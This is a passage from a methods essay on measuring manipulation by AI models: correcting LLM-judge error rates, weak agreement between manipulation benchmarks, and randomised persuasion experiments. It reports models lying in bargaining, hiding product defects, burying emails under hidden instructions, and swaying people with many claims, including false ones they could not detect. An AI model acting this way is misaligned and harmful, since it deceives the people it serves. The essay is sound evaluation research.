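| Corrected, specificity 0.99 | 31.6% | 8.4% | 23.2 points | 3.8 |

Under either correction, explicit steering still produced many more cues, and the gap in percentage points hardly changes. But the rate without explicit steering, which matters more to someone asking how the model behaves when nobody tells it to manipulate, halves under one assumption and barely changes under the other. The claim that steering made manipulation 3.4 times as common would therefore be unreliable, because that ratio depends on the rate without steering.

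Specificity is hard to estimate precisely with few labels. Suppose people label 100 replies as clean and the judge wrongly flags five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so the corrected version of the 8.8% would lie between zero and about 7%. If the judge wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 clean replies, the corrected rate would lie between roughly 3% and 6%. These ranges leave out uncertainty in the sensitivity and the observed rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty.

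The correction also fails when the judge is poor. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags clean and manipulative replies equally often. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies any error in the inputs. On the challenge set, an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 imply that J was at most 0.19. This bound is also calculated rather than reported, and it assumes that both figures pool all eight cues. If the judge performed this poorly on every reply, no formula could recover a trustworthy rate.

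A judge that misses every failure reports a 0% failure rate, so a 0% result puts no limit on the true rate unless someone has independent human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. A developer who announces that a model showed no manipulation therefore needs people to have read some of the replies the judge passed.

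### When error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors as often in the conversations being scored as in the validation set. The published figures suggest that this assumption fails in Akbulut and colleagues' study. If the accuracy, precision and recall on clear examples pool all eight cues, they imply a false-positive rate of about 4.6% for each cue. The judge flags a reply if it finds any of the eight, so if its errors were independent, it would flag about 31% of replies that contain no cues (1 − 0.954⁸, again calculated from published figures). In the study, it flagged only 8.8% of all replies, including those that did contain cues.

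The eight checks may not be independent, since a heated but fair reply could set off several at once. Even if all the false alarms fell on the same replies, though, the judge would flag at least 4.6% of innocent ones. In synthetic control conversations, where the model had instructions to help a simulated user reach a decision, it flagged 1.9%. The false-positive rate from the clear validation examples therefore doesn't hold in those conversations, and it is unlikely to hold in the real ones. The judge seems to raise fewer false alarms on ordinary replies, but if its false-positive rate changed between settings, its detection rate may have changed too. These figures don't show whether it still catches 94% of real cues.

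The calculation also mixes units. The recall of 0.938 seems to describe decisions about single cues, while the 30.3% and 8.8% describe whole replies. *Catching One in Five* warns against combining the two, because the formula needs a sensitivity measured on the same unit as the rate. The corrected rates in the table combine them anyway, so they are useful only for showing how easily the result changes. A tester who wants to correct a per-reply rate should have people decide whether each reply contains any cue.

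A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels of two LLM judges put it 12 to 13 points behind. Applying the standard correction with one shared set of error rates increased the apparent gap to 22 to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, so the shared error rates suited neither model. Fiedler's judges were grading correctness, and manipulation judges may not fail to the same degree. But a judge could easily be better at noticing one model's blunt guilt trips than another's polite ones, and a ranking of the two would then be wrong in the same way.

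Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample also hold for the other data it labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-labelled pairs to estimate a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968), then corrected its labels on 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs compared two human reviewers, which none of the 164 did. The paper fairly calls the assumption plausible but untested, which lets readers discount the result if they wish.

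### What an adequate check needs

The most direct remedy is to take the human labels from the conversations that the score describes. Suppose a judge flags 880 of 10,000 replies. The tester draws 200 of the flagged replies and 400 of the passed ones at random and has people label them without seeing the judge's answer. If 70% of the flagged sample and 2% of the passed sample contain a cue, the estimated total is 616 + 182 = 798 replies, or 8.0%. This calculation uses no error rates from another dataset. The number of missed cues is still uncertain, since eight cues in 400 passed replies are consistent with about 80 to 360 missed cues overall, so the next batch of human labels should probably go to replies that the judge passed.

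Testers with a small budget may do better without a judge. Lee and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise estimate when testers use them to correct a judge or to score replies directly. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people vote for the better of two answers, direct scoring was more precise than correcting any of the seven judges they tried, though the strongest judge came close. On an easier benchmark, correcting a judge could already be the better choice. Manipulation seems closer to Chatbot Arena in difficulty.

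Testers also need separate error rates for each cue, because a pooled figure mostly reflects the common ones. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group) were the most frequent cues in Akbulut and colleagues' conversations. A judge could miss nearly every false promise without much effect on its overall recall. A developer relying on that judge could then report that false promises had disappeared when the judge had only failed to detect them.

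Testers should also validate the judge for each subject and language, and report its results only where they have done so. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but reported cue rates from real conversations only for public policy, because they had validated the judge only there. The participants in these experiments lived in Britain, the United States and India, and a judge that works on one country's English may do worse on another's. Caban cites a study of 60 language varieties in which LLM judges' agreement with human raters on toxic language differed systematically between dialects.

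Validation also has to be repeated when either the judge or the tested model changes. If the tester replaces the judge, or its provider updates the underlying model, the new version can label the same replies and the tester can compare its labels with the existing human ones, which takes little work. A new version of the tested model, including one with a mitigation, takes more work because its replies are new and people have to label a fresh sample.

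Testers can make a judge easier to audit by having it quote the words that justify each label. A simple program can then check whether each quotation appears in the reply. When Caban did this with his three models, 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the source. People should first read the labels whose quotations can't be found, although those labels may still be correct.

Even a well-validated judge measures only propensity. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) ran several published manipulation detectors on 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot, and compared the results with how much each person's belief had changed. For the three detectors with yes-or-no outputs, the correlations ranged from −0.023 to 0.039, effectively zero.

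### Scoring by rule

Some tests replace the judge with a rule-based scorer, a short program that compares the model's output with a known answer. On the investment platform, a program could search each summary for the riskier fund's 2% fee and count the summaries that leave it out. It would give the same result every time, cost almost nothing to run, and need no new validation when a judge is updated.

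A consistent rule can still be wrong. The fee rule would penalise a summary that said "two per cent" and approve one that said "the fee is only 2%, which you'll never notice". Caban reports that, in a preprint by Gurram, a scorer that searched for fixed strings of text agreed with human annotators barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa (a relative of alpha for two raters) of 0.049. A single LLM judge reached 0.567, and the two humans reached 0.835 with each other. Caban also describes an airline-booking benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

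The larger limitation is that a rule needs a task with a known right answer. The fee, the fund's worst year and the true closing date of an offer are all known, so rules suit omissions, false statements and invented deadlines. No program can look up whether a remark about someone's children is a guilt trip, so tests of guilt, fear and flattery will still need a judge. But a tester can add some questions with known answers to the judge's workload. Any wrong answer to these is clearly the judge's error, and the tester can find it without paying an expert.

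## Checking whether scores agree across tasks

A reliable judge makes the labels on one test trustworthy, but the claim "model X is more manipulative than model Y" also assumes that manipulation is a trait models carry from task to task. If it is, different tests of manipulation should rank the same models in roughly the same order (convergent validity). That ranking should also not simply match the ranking on tests of something else (discriminant validity). General capability is one likely confounder, since a stronger model may manipulate better because it does most things better. Obedience is another, since many tests tell or allow the model to manipulate.

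Testers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (one ranking reverses the other) to 1 (the rankings are identical). It ignores the size of the scores, so it can compare a test that reports percentages with one that reports a total out of 150.

### Six models in six environments

Zaman and colleagues ran this check on Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their technical settings list identifiers for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the exact versions of those two models are uncertain. They tested each model in six environments and used fixed rules to calculate the main scores.

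| Environment | What the model does | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself, after each states how much it values them | How often a stated value exceeds the true one by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argues the false side of a factual claim before three language-model jurors | How often the jurors' average belief moves its way by at least 10 points out of 100 |
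| Village Commons | Plays eight rounds with five other agents, each choosing how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pool | The share of its tokens that it keeps |
| Sales | Answers a scripted buyer's five factual questions about a product | The share of answers that are misleading or false |
| Committee | Rates four candidates while secretly affiliated with one of them | How far it favours that candidate over comparable ones, before any discussion |
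| Inbox Triage | Sorts 20 emails for a product manager, under a hidden instruction to play down one topic | How much more often it buries important emails on that topic than on others |

Zaman and colleagues varied three settings, which they call axes. Framing has five levels, from an instruction to be honest to permission to mislead. Incentive has three levels. In Bargaining it is a penalty for misstating a value, and elsewhere it is a sentence in the prompt, such as a promise of points for each sale. Difficulty also has three levels and describes how much the facts or the audience hinder the model. In Sales, for example, it ranges from a product with no defects to one with several severe ones. The combinations and repetitions came to 13,590 scenarios.

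They then ranked the models by manipulation rate under the permissive framing. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055 across the ten pairs of the first five environments. Four pairs had negative correlations, and none had a correlation above 0.55. Debate and Sales had a correlation of −0.54, and the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. Debate and Village Commons had a correlation of −0.60.

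Individual models show the same inconsistency. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest lie rate in Bargaining (9.5% across all settings) but the highest suppression score in Inbox Triage under the permissive framing (0.72). Under the same framing, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% of its tokens in Village Commons but gave misleading or false answers to only 19% of the buyer's questions in Sales.

### Which settings matter in which environment

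The environments also differed in what made models manipulate more. The table gives the average strength of each axis's effect across the six models. The scores use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Environment | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.112 | **0.250** | 0.034 |
| Debate | 0.007 | 0.014 | **0.056** |
| Village Commons | **0.168** | 0.054 | 0.023 |
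| Sales | 0.026 | 0.010 | **0.087** |
| Committee | 0.327 | 0.181 | **0.603** |
| Inbox Triage | **0.104** | 0.079 | 0.017 |

Zaman and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from the philosophy of language. In Debate, Sales and Committee, the model misrepresents how things are, which they call assertive manipulation. In Bargaining, Village Commons and Inbox Triage, it misrepresents what it will do or takes a manipulative action, which they call commissive manipulation. Difficulty mattered most in the assertive environments, while framing or incentive mattered most in the commissive ones. A tester who varied only the instructions would therefore find a large effect in Village Commons and almost none in Debate.

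They found this division in the first five environments, then added Inbox Triage to test it and registered their predictions before running the new environment. They predicted that framing would have at least twice the effect of difficulty, that the incentive effect would stay below 0.10, and that framing would have the largest effect of the three. All three predictions held, and framing had 6.1 times the effect of difficulty. This is better evidence than a pattern found after the fact. But Claude and GPT-5.5 hardly responded to any of the three settings, and Grok 4 responded slightly more to incentive than to framing. The predictions were also about the settings rather than model rankings, so their success doesn't confirm that rankings fail to carry over between tasks.

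The statistical support for the division is weaker than it first looks. Difficulty had the largest effect in 17 of the 18 pairings of a model with an assertive environment, and in none of the 18 with a commissive one. However, the six models in an environment face the same scenarios, so the comparison is effectively between three environments and three others. A test that accounts for this gave p = 0.106, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the division made no difference. Zaman and colleagues write that the gap "survives" this test, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Part of the pattern may also be built into the environments. In Sales, for example, difficulty was bound to matter because a seller whose product has no defects has little to lie about.

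### What a correlation across six models can show

Spearman's formula squares the difference between each model's two ranks (d) and adds up the squares. With n models and no ties:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For six models this reduces to 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 35. Suppose models A and F have manipulation rates of 31% and 30% on an invented second test, and a rerun changes only those rates, to 30% and 31%.

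| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | d² | Rank on test 2, rerun | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 28 | | 38 |

Changing two models' scores by one percentage point moved the correlation from weak agreement (1 − 28/35 = 0.20) to weak disagreement (1 − 38/35 = −0.09).

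If two tests were unrelated, their correlation across six models would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction, and both −0.60 and 0.55 are well short of that. The correlation of −0.54 is therefore not enough to conclude that models that manipulate in debates tend to be honest in sales.

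The average of the ten correlations is more informative than any one of them. Zaman and colleagues give no interval for it, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about −0.1 to 0.6. The data are compatible with a moderate common trait but hard to reconcile with a strong one, which would put the average near 0.9.

Some of the rankings also rest on few runs. Dividing the published totals gives 180 Bargaining scenarios per model under the permissive framing, but only 45 in Sales, 36 in Committee and 18 in Village Commons. Most combinations of model, setting and test item ran only once or twice. Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero:

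observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. When Zaman and colleagues reworded the framing instructions in Bargaining and Sales, the models' ranking by sensitivity to framing stayed the same, which is reassuring about reliability. Their result in Committee is less reassuring. They ranked the models by sensitivity to framing across all five levels and again across the middle three, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.943, although both came from the same environment.

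### Different acts under one name

The five rankings may also disagree because they measure different things. The Debate score depends on whether jurors, which are language models rather than people, change their minds, so it measures efficacy. The Sales score measures propensity. The Committee score comes from a private rating that the model submits before it tries to influence anyone. In Village Commons, an agent that promises to contribute 15 of its 20 tokens and does so still gets an exploitation score of 0.25.

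Zaman and colleagues' published transcripts include some odd results. In a Bargaining example, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 have true values of 1 and 80. The first admits that its true value is below 10, the second proposes that both state 80, and they do. The rule counts this as a lie by the first copy, although it deceived nobody. In a Sales example, the buyer asks about known issues with a used car whose timing belt is due. The seller replies that the car "runs great" and needs only routine maintenance, and the rule marks the answer as accurate. The Sales rule had agreed with human labels on all 30 answers in a validation sample, but a sample that small could easily contain no errors even if the rule were wrong several per cent of the time.

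Even the permissive framing differs between tasks. In Bargaining, it allows the model to misrepresent its valuation. In Village Commons, it gives the model a secret goal of deceiving the others and instructs it to make false accusations. The Bargaining ranking therefore reflects what models do when deception is allowed, while the Village Commons ranking reflects how fully they follow an order to deceive.

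### The same check on 56 benchmarks

A much larger study suggests that weak agreement is common among safety tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks, based on what the original papers said they measured, into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They removed four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the typical one, and four that mostly rewarded the right answer format. They then calculated Spearman correlations between the remaining 48.

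Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently, but benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others for the same concept. An analysis of individual questions found a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers on pairs of benchmarks in two ways, using either one underlying trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. When both benchmarks measured the same concept, separate traits improved predictions by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

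Some tests also failed the discriminant check. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong when the text says only that Maria and John both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A manipulation test could fail in the same way if it counts every false statement about a fund as manipulation, since some of these will be arithmetic mistakes.

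Desai and colleagues found that, across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. Format and concept are hard to separate here, because LLM judges scored nearly all the refusal tests and none of the reasoning tests. The most informative case is a multiple-choice refusal test, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests scored by LLM judges. If two manipulation benchmarks both rely on an LLM judge, some of their agreement may come from the judge.

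Desai and colleagues did not include manipulation or deception among their 11 concepts, and they excluded multi-turn tests. The nearest benchmarks are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a test of sycophancy. They classified the first as a test of knowledge and the second as a test of unsafe behaviour. The study is therefore indirect evidence about manipulation scores. It does show that a safety test can pass this kind of check, because OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other tests of over-refusal than with any of the three capabilities they compared it with.

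### Capability and obedience

CogManip allows a rough discriminant check on manipulation itself. Yue and colleagues compared its totals with scores from the Arena leaderboard, which uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena. Arena scores were available for 12 of the 13 models. Five scored above 1420:

| Model | Arena score | Average CogManip total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1492 | Above 30 |
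| GPT-5.4 | 1468 | Below 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1462 | Above 30 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1448 | Above 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1424 | Above 30 |

No other model averaged above 30. If capability and manipulation totals were unrelated, the four models with the highest totals would all be among the five with the highest Arena scores only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the cut-off of 1420 is just below DeepSeek-V3.2's score. But the pattern is probably not due to chance, and CogManip totals may partly measure capability.

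Yue and colleagues suggest that stronger general abilities increase the potential for manipulation, and that GPT-5.4's training may have separated ability from manipulation. The result has other possible explanations. A stronger model may score higher because it is better at following CogManip's instruction to pursue a hidden objective. Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability, since voters may reward flattery, which CogManip counts as manipulation.

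GPT-5.4 might have ignored the hidden objective, pursued it honestly, or manipulated in ways the judge missed. It wrote the shortest reasoning of all 13 models, which gave the judge less evidence of a plan. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest reasoning and was not among the top four.

Capability can also make two manipulation tests appear to agree. Suppose their rankings have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with general capability. The partial correlation, which estimates the agreement that would remain among equally capable models, is

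(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) = 0.01 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.02

Capability would then explain nearly all the apparent agreement between manipulation scores across tasks. The tester can do the same calculation for obedience by measuring how well each model follows harmless instructions.

Low capability can also look like honesty. In Bargaining, the highest penalty made lying a losing strategy, and the five models with step-by-step reasoning switched on almost stopped lying. Llama, which has no such reasoning, barely changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that it wasn't weighing costs and benefits at all, so its low lie rate may be a poor measure of its honesty.

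### No general trait, or poor instruments

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate and that their behaviour depends on the task. This is plausible. People who exaggerate when haggling do not necessarily lie to their colleagues, and developers may have trained a model hard against false product claims without considering how it sorts email. The alternative is that models do differ in a general tendency to manipulate, and that small samples and mismatched scores hide it. The existing data can't settle the question, but a study with the following features could:

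- **Repeat runs of each test on the same models.** If a test doesn't reproduce its own ranking, its low correlation with other tests says nothing about the trait.
- **Many more models.** With 50 models, the standard deviation of a chance correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.14. They should come from many developers, because versions of one model tend to behave alike.
- **The same act in several settings.** A tester could count concealed defects in the sale of a car, an investment fund and a flat, with identical instructions and scoring.
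- **Different acts in the same setting.** The car seller could also have chances to invent a deadline or make the buyer feel guilty.
- **Separate measures of capability and obedience**, so that the tester can remove their influence.

If reliable tests of the same act ranked models differently across settings, that would be strong evidence against a general trait. If the rankings agreed across settings for the same act but not between acts, models would have several narrower tendencies, such as concealing facts or applying pressure. Agreement across both acts and settings, after allowing for capability and obedience, would support a general trait and count against the instruments used so far.

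A combined score can be useful even when its parts are weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not rise and fall together. A manipulation total could likewise summarize separate problems that each matter. Its designer would then have to justify the choice of problems and their weights, because agreement between the problem scores would no longer be evidence that the total is valid.

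### Headline scores and leaderboards

On present evidence, anyone reporting a single manipulation score should name the task that produced it. Llama 3.3 70B ranks as the least manipulative of the six models on Bargaining and the most manipulative on Inbox Triage under the permissive framing. Averaging the two would put it somewhere in between, which would not help a company choosing a model for either job. A company that wants a sales assistant should look at sales tests, preferably ones run with the instructions it plans to use.

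Developers who publish an average should also publish the rate for each task and show how the ranking of models changes when they leave out each task in turn. If the ranking changes much, it depends mostly on which tasks the leaderboard's designer chose. Designers of new benchmarks can check agreement with existing tests fairly easily, because Desai and colleagues have released each model's scores on every benchmark and question. A designer could run the new test on some of the same models and see whether its ranking is closer to those from the safety tests or the reasoning tests.

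## Measuring what the model does to people

Leaderboards mostly rank models by the text they produce. Measuring a model's effect on people requires a randomised experiment. If the tester randomly assigns people either to talk to the model or to do something else, the two groups will be alike on average in other respects, so the tester can attribute a large enough difference between them to the conversation.

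### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Their 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay.

Each participant first gave a starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six information cards as the control condition. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal such as promoting the riskier of two funds. Under explicit steering, its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the instructions left this out and forbade the model to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The control cards were also one-sided, and in finance three praised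 one fund and three criticised the other.

Participants then gave their position again and received two offers to act, one free and one that cost money.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Split of an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one | Preference between two supplements, one stronger but with more side effects or unknowns |
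| Free offer | Sign a petition | Talk to a financial adviser | Talk to a health adviser |
| Offer that cost money | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a non-profit | Stake a $1 bonus on the chosen split | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all invented, as a debriefing explained at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues turned the two positions into yes-or-no outcomes. A belief "flipped" if the participant started on the opposite side from the goal and crossed the midpoint. It was "strengthened" if the participant started neutral or on the goal's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These thresholds make the results easy to count but lose information about how far people moved. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has flipped, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 counts as unchanged.

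### From counts to odds ratios

These are the results for participants in finance who began by preferring the fund that the model or the cards argued against.

| | Flipped | Did not flip | Share that flipped | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 327 | 175 | 65% | 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87 |
| Information cards | 153 | 282 | 35% | 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54 |

The odds are the number of people who flipped for each person who did not. Dividing one group's odds by the other's gives the odds ratio, 1.87 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation and the cards did equally well. The uncertainty comes from the four counts:

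95% interval = exp(ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/327 + 1/175 + 1/153 + 1/282))

This gives 2.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

People were about 1.85 times as likely to flip (65% against 35%), although the odds ratio was 3.4. The two figures are close when an outcome is rare and differ more when it is common, as it is here. A reader who sees only the odds ratio will probably overestimate the effect, so a tester should also give the two percentages.

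The effects on how participants used their money were smaller. In public policy, 14.7% of participants donated after explicit steering and 12.1% after the cards, an odds ratio of 1.25 with an interval that just includes 1. In health, 11.0% and 9.7% gave up some of their bonus for a trial. Only finance showed a clear difference, with 62% staking their bonus after explicit steering and 52% after the cards. Even that result is hard to interpret because, as Akbulut and colleagues describe the measure, participants staked the bonus on their own split, which did not have to favour the model's fund. Someone who resisted the model and trusted her own judgement could apparently count as a success for the model.

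### How much the control decides

The odds ratio depends as much on the cards as on the model. This is clearest in the figures for strengthened beliefs.

| | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 316 of 644 (49%) | 333 of 567 (59%) |
| Information cards | 99 of 588 (17%) | 315 of 546 (58%) |
| Odds ratio | 4.8 | 1.04 |

The model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance, but its odds ratio in health is close to 1 because the cards did almost as well there. The odds ratio in finance would have been 0.7 if the finance cards had been as effective as the health cards, and the one in health would have been 7 if the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards. Either change would reverse the ranking of the two subjects by odds ratio, even with the same model.

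King writes that the model was least effective at manipulating people on health. That is true relative to the cards, but it may not mean that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two other explanations, and both could be right. The health cards may have been unusually appealing, because they looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. The model's safety training may also have made it dull on health. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and the health conversations strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%).

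*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines that can be used to judge such designs. They are drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, though the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Two of the guidelines are that testers should justify their choice of control and that the conditions should look and work the same apart from the AI. Cards and a chat differ in length, format and apparent source, and cards can't answer questions. The odds ratios therefore combine the effect of the content of the model's messages with the effect of having a conversation.

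The right control depends on the claim. To measure a conversation's total influence, a tester can compare it with a chat about something irrelevant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group discussed a neutral, non-political topic with a chatbot. To measure what conversation adds to a one-sided text, the tester needs a text of that kind as the control, such as the cards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of comparison, and found a conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written.

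A third option is to compare the model with what people would otherwise use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. The control group would have web search and other ordinary tools, because comparing AI users with people who have no tools exaggerates what the AI adds. On the investment platform, the equivalent control group would be customers who read the funds' websites.

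None of these controls isolates the effect of the hidden goal. To measure that effect, the control group should talk to the same model in the same window, but with the model instructed to help them reach their own decision. Akbulut and colleagues included such a condition only in their simulated conversations.

A claim should name its control for the same reason. *Principles and Guidelines* has a template that also covers the participants, the task, the effect and its uncertainty, and the period. For the finance result, the claim might read: "Among crowdworkers in three countries who initially preferred the one of two invented funds that was not being promoted, a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to use manipulative cues, raised the share who switched to 65%, from 35% among those who read six one-sided cards instead (odds ratio 3.4, 95% interval 2.6 to 4.5). Preferences were measured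 straight afterwards." The study supports all of this, but not the shorter claim that "AI triples the odds of changing your mind".

### More cues, but often no more influence

In public policy, explicit steering produced more cues but did not significantly increase the model's influence on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, Akbulut and colleagues found a significant difference between the two steering conditions in three of 12 comparisons. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance and health, and flipped more beliefs in health (55% against 41%). But the researchers reported cue rates only for public policy, so it isn't clear that cues caused these differences. Participants in health also found the explicitly steered model more knowledgeable and helpful, which suggests that it may have given better answers. Only the non-explicit instructions banned misinformation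 and deception, so the two conditions differed in more than their use of cues.

The policy result is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Explicit steering strengthened 56.2% of eligible beliefs and non-explicit steering 55.1%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for such results. The tester decides in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checks whether the 90% interval for the actual difference lies entirely within that limit. The interval runs from about −3.4 to 5.6 percentage points, so the two conditions would count as equivalent if the limit had been ten points, but the question would remain open if it had been five. Similarly, the odds ratio of 1.04 in health doesn't show that the conversations had no effect.

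Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Disparaging an out-group, or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, was associated with more change in belief. They did not correct these correlations for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. The correlations also don't show causation, because the cues were not randomly assigned. For example, a model may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make these appeals look less effective than they are.

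The list of cues may explain part of the mismatch. Its eight entries include false promises and false urgency, but not ordinary false statements. A model that wrongly told a participant that the riskier fund had never had a losing year could change her mind without raising its cue rate. The propensity measure would then miss a form of manipulation that the efficacy measure detected.

Efficacy includes the effects of both good arguments and guilt trips. It also includes people who may end up better off, because the model argued for the steady fund in some conversations and for the riskier one in others.

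### Information as the main driver

In other large experiments, much of the persuasion seems to come from the amount of information the model gives. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (recasting an issue in terms of moral values), supplying facts and evidence, and a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

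The information strategy moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and the basic prompt moved them by 8.3. Moral reframing was less persuasive than the basic prompt. Each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than a point. The study also found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

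The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI with human persuaders. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Compared with the neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

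The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

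This evidence is convincing, but it does not isolate the effect of the claims themselves. The limit on the models changed the length, speed and content of their messages at once, and the strategies in the earlier study changed both the number of facts and the style. The models may have persuaded people because they gave more reasons, because a long list looked impressive, or because people had less time to think of objections.

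The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues also counts misrepresented information as manipulation, so persuasion by information is not always rational or harmless. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were poor at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A model could therefore manipulate people mainly with false claims, without making anyone feel guilty or afraid.

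Restricting a model to accurate information may matter more when it is arguing for something false. The model that Costello and colleagues restricted in this way presumably had few true facts to use in promoting conspiracy theories. On an ordinary policy question, there are usually plenty of true facts on both sides.

The last experiment in the 2026 study tested behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model, a professional fundraiser or the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve, so its persuasion may have been entirely rational, but we can't tell from the size of the effect.

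### Isolating the effect of a cue

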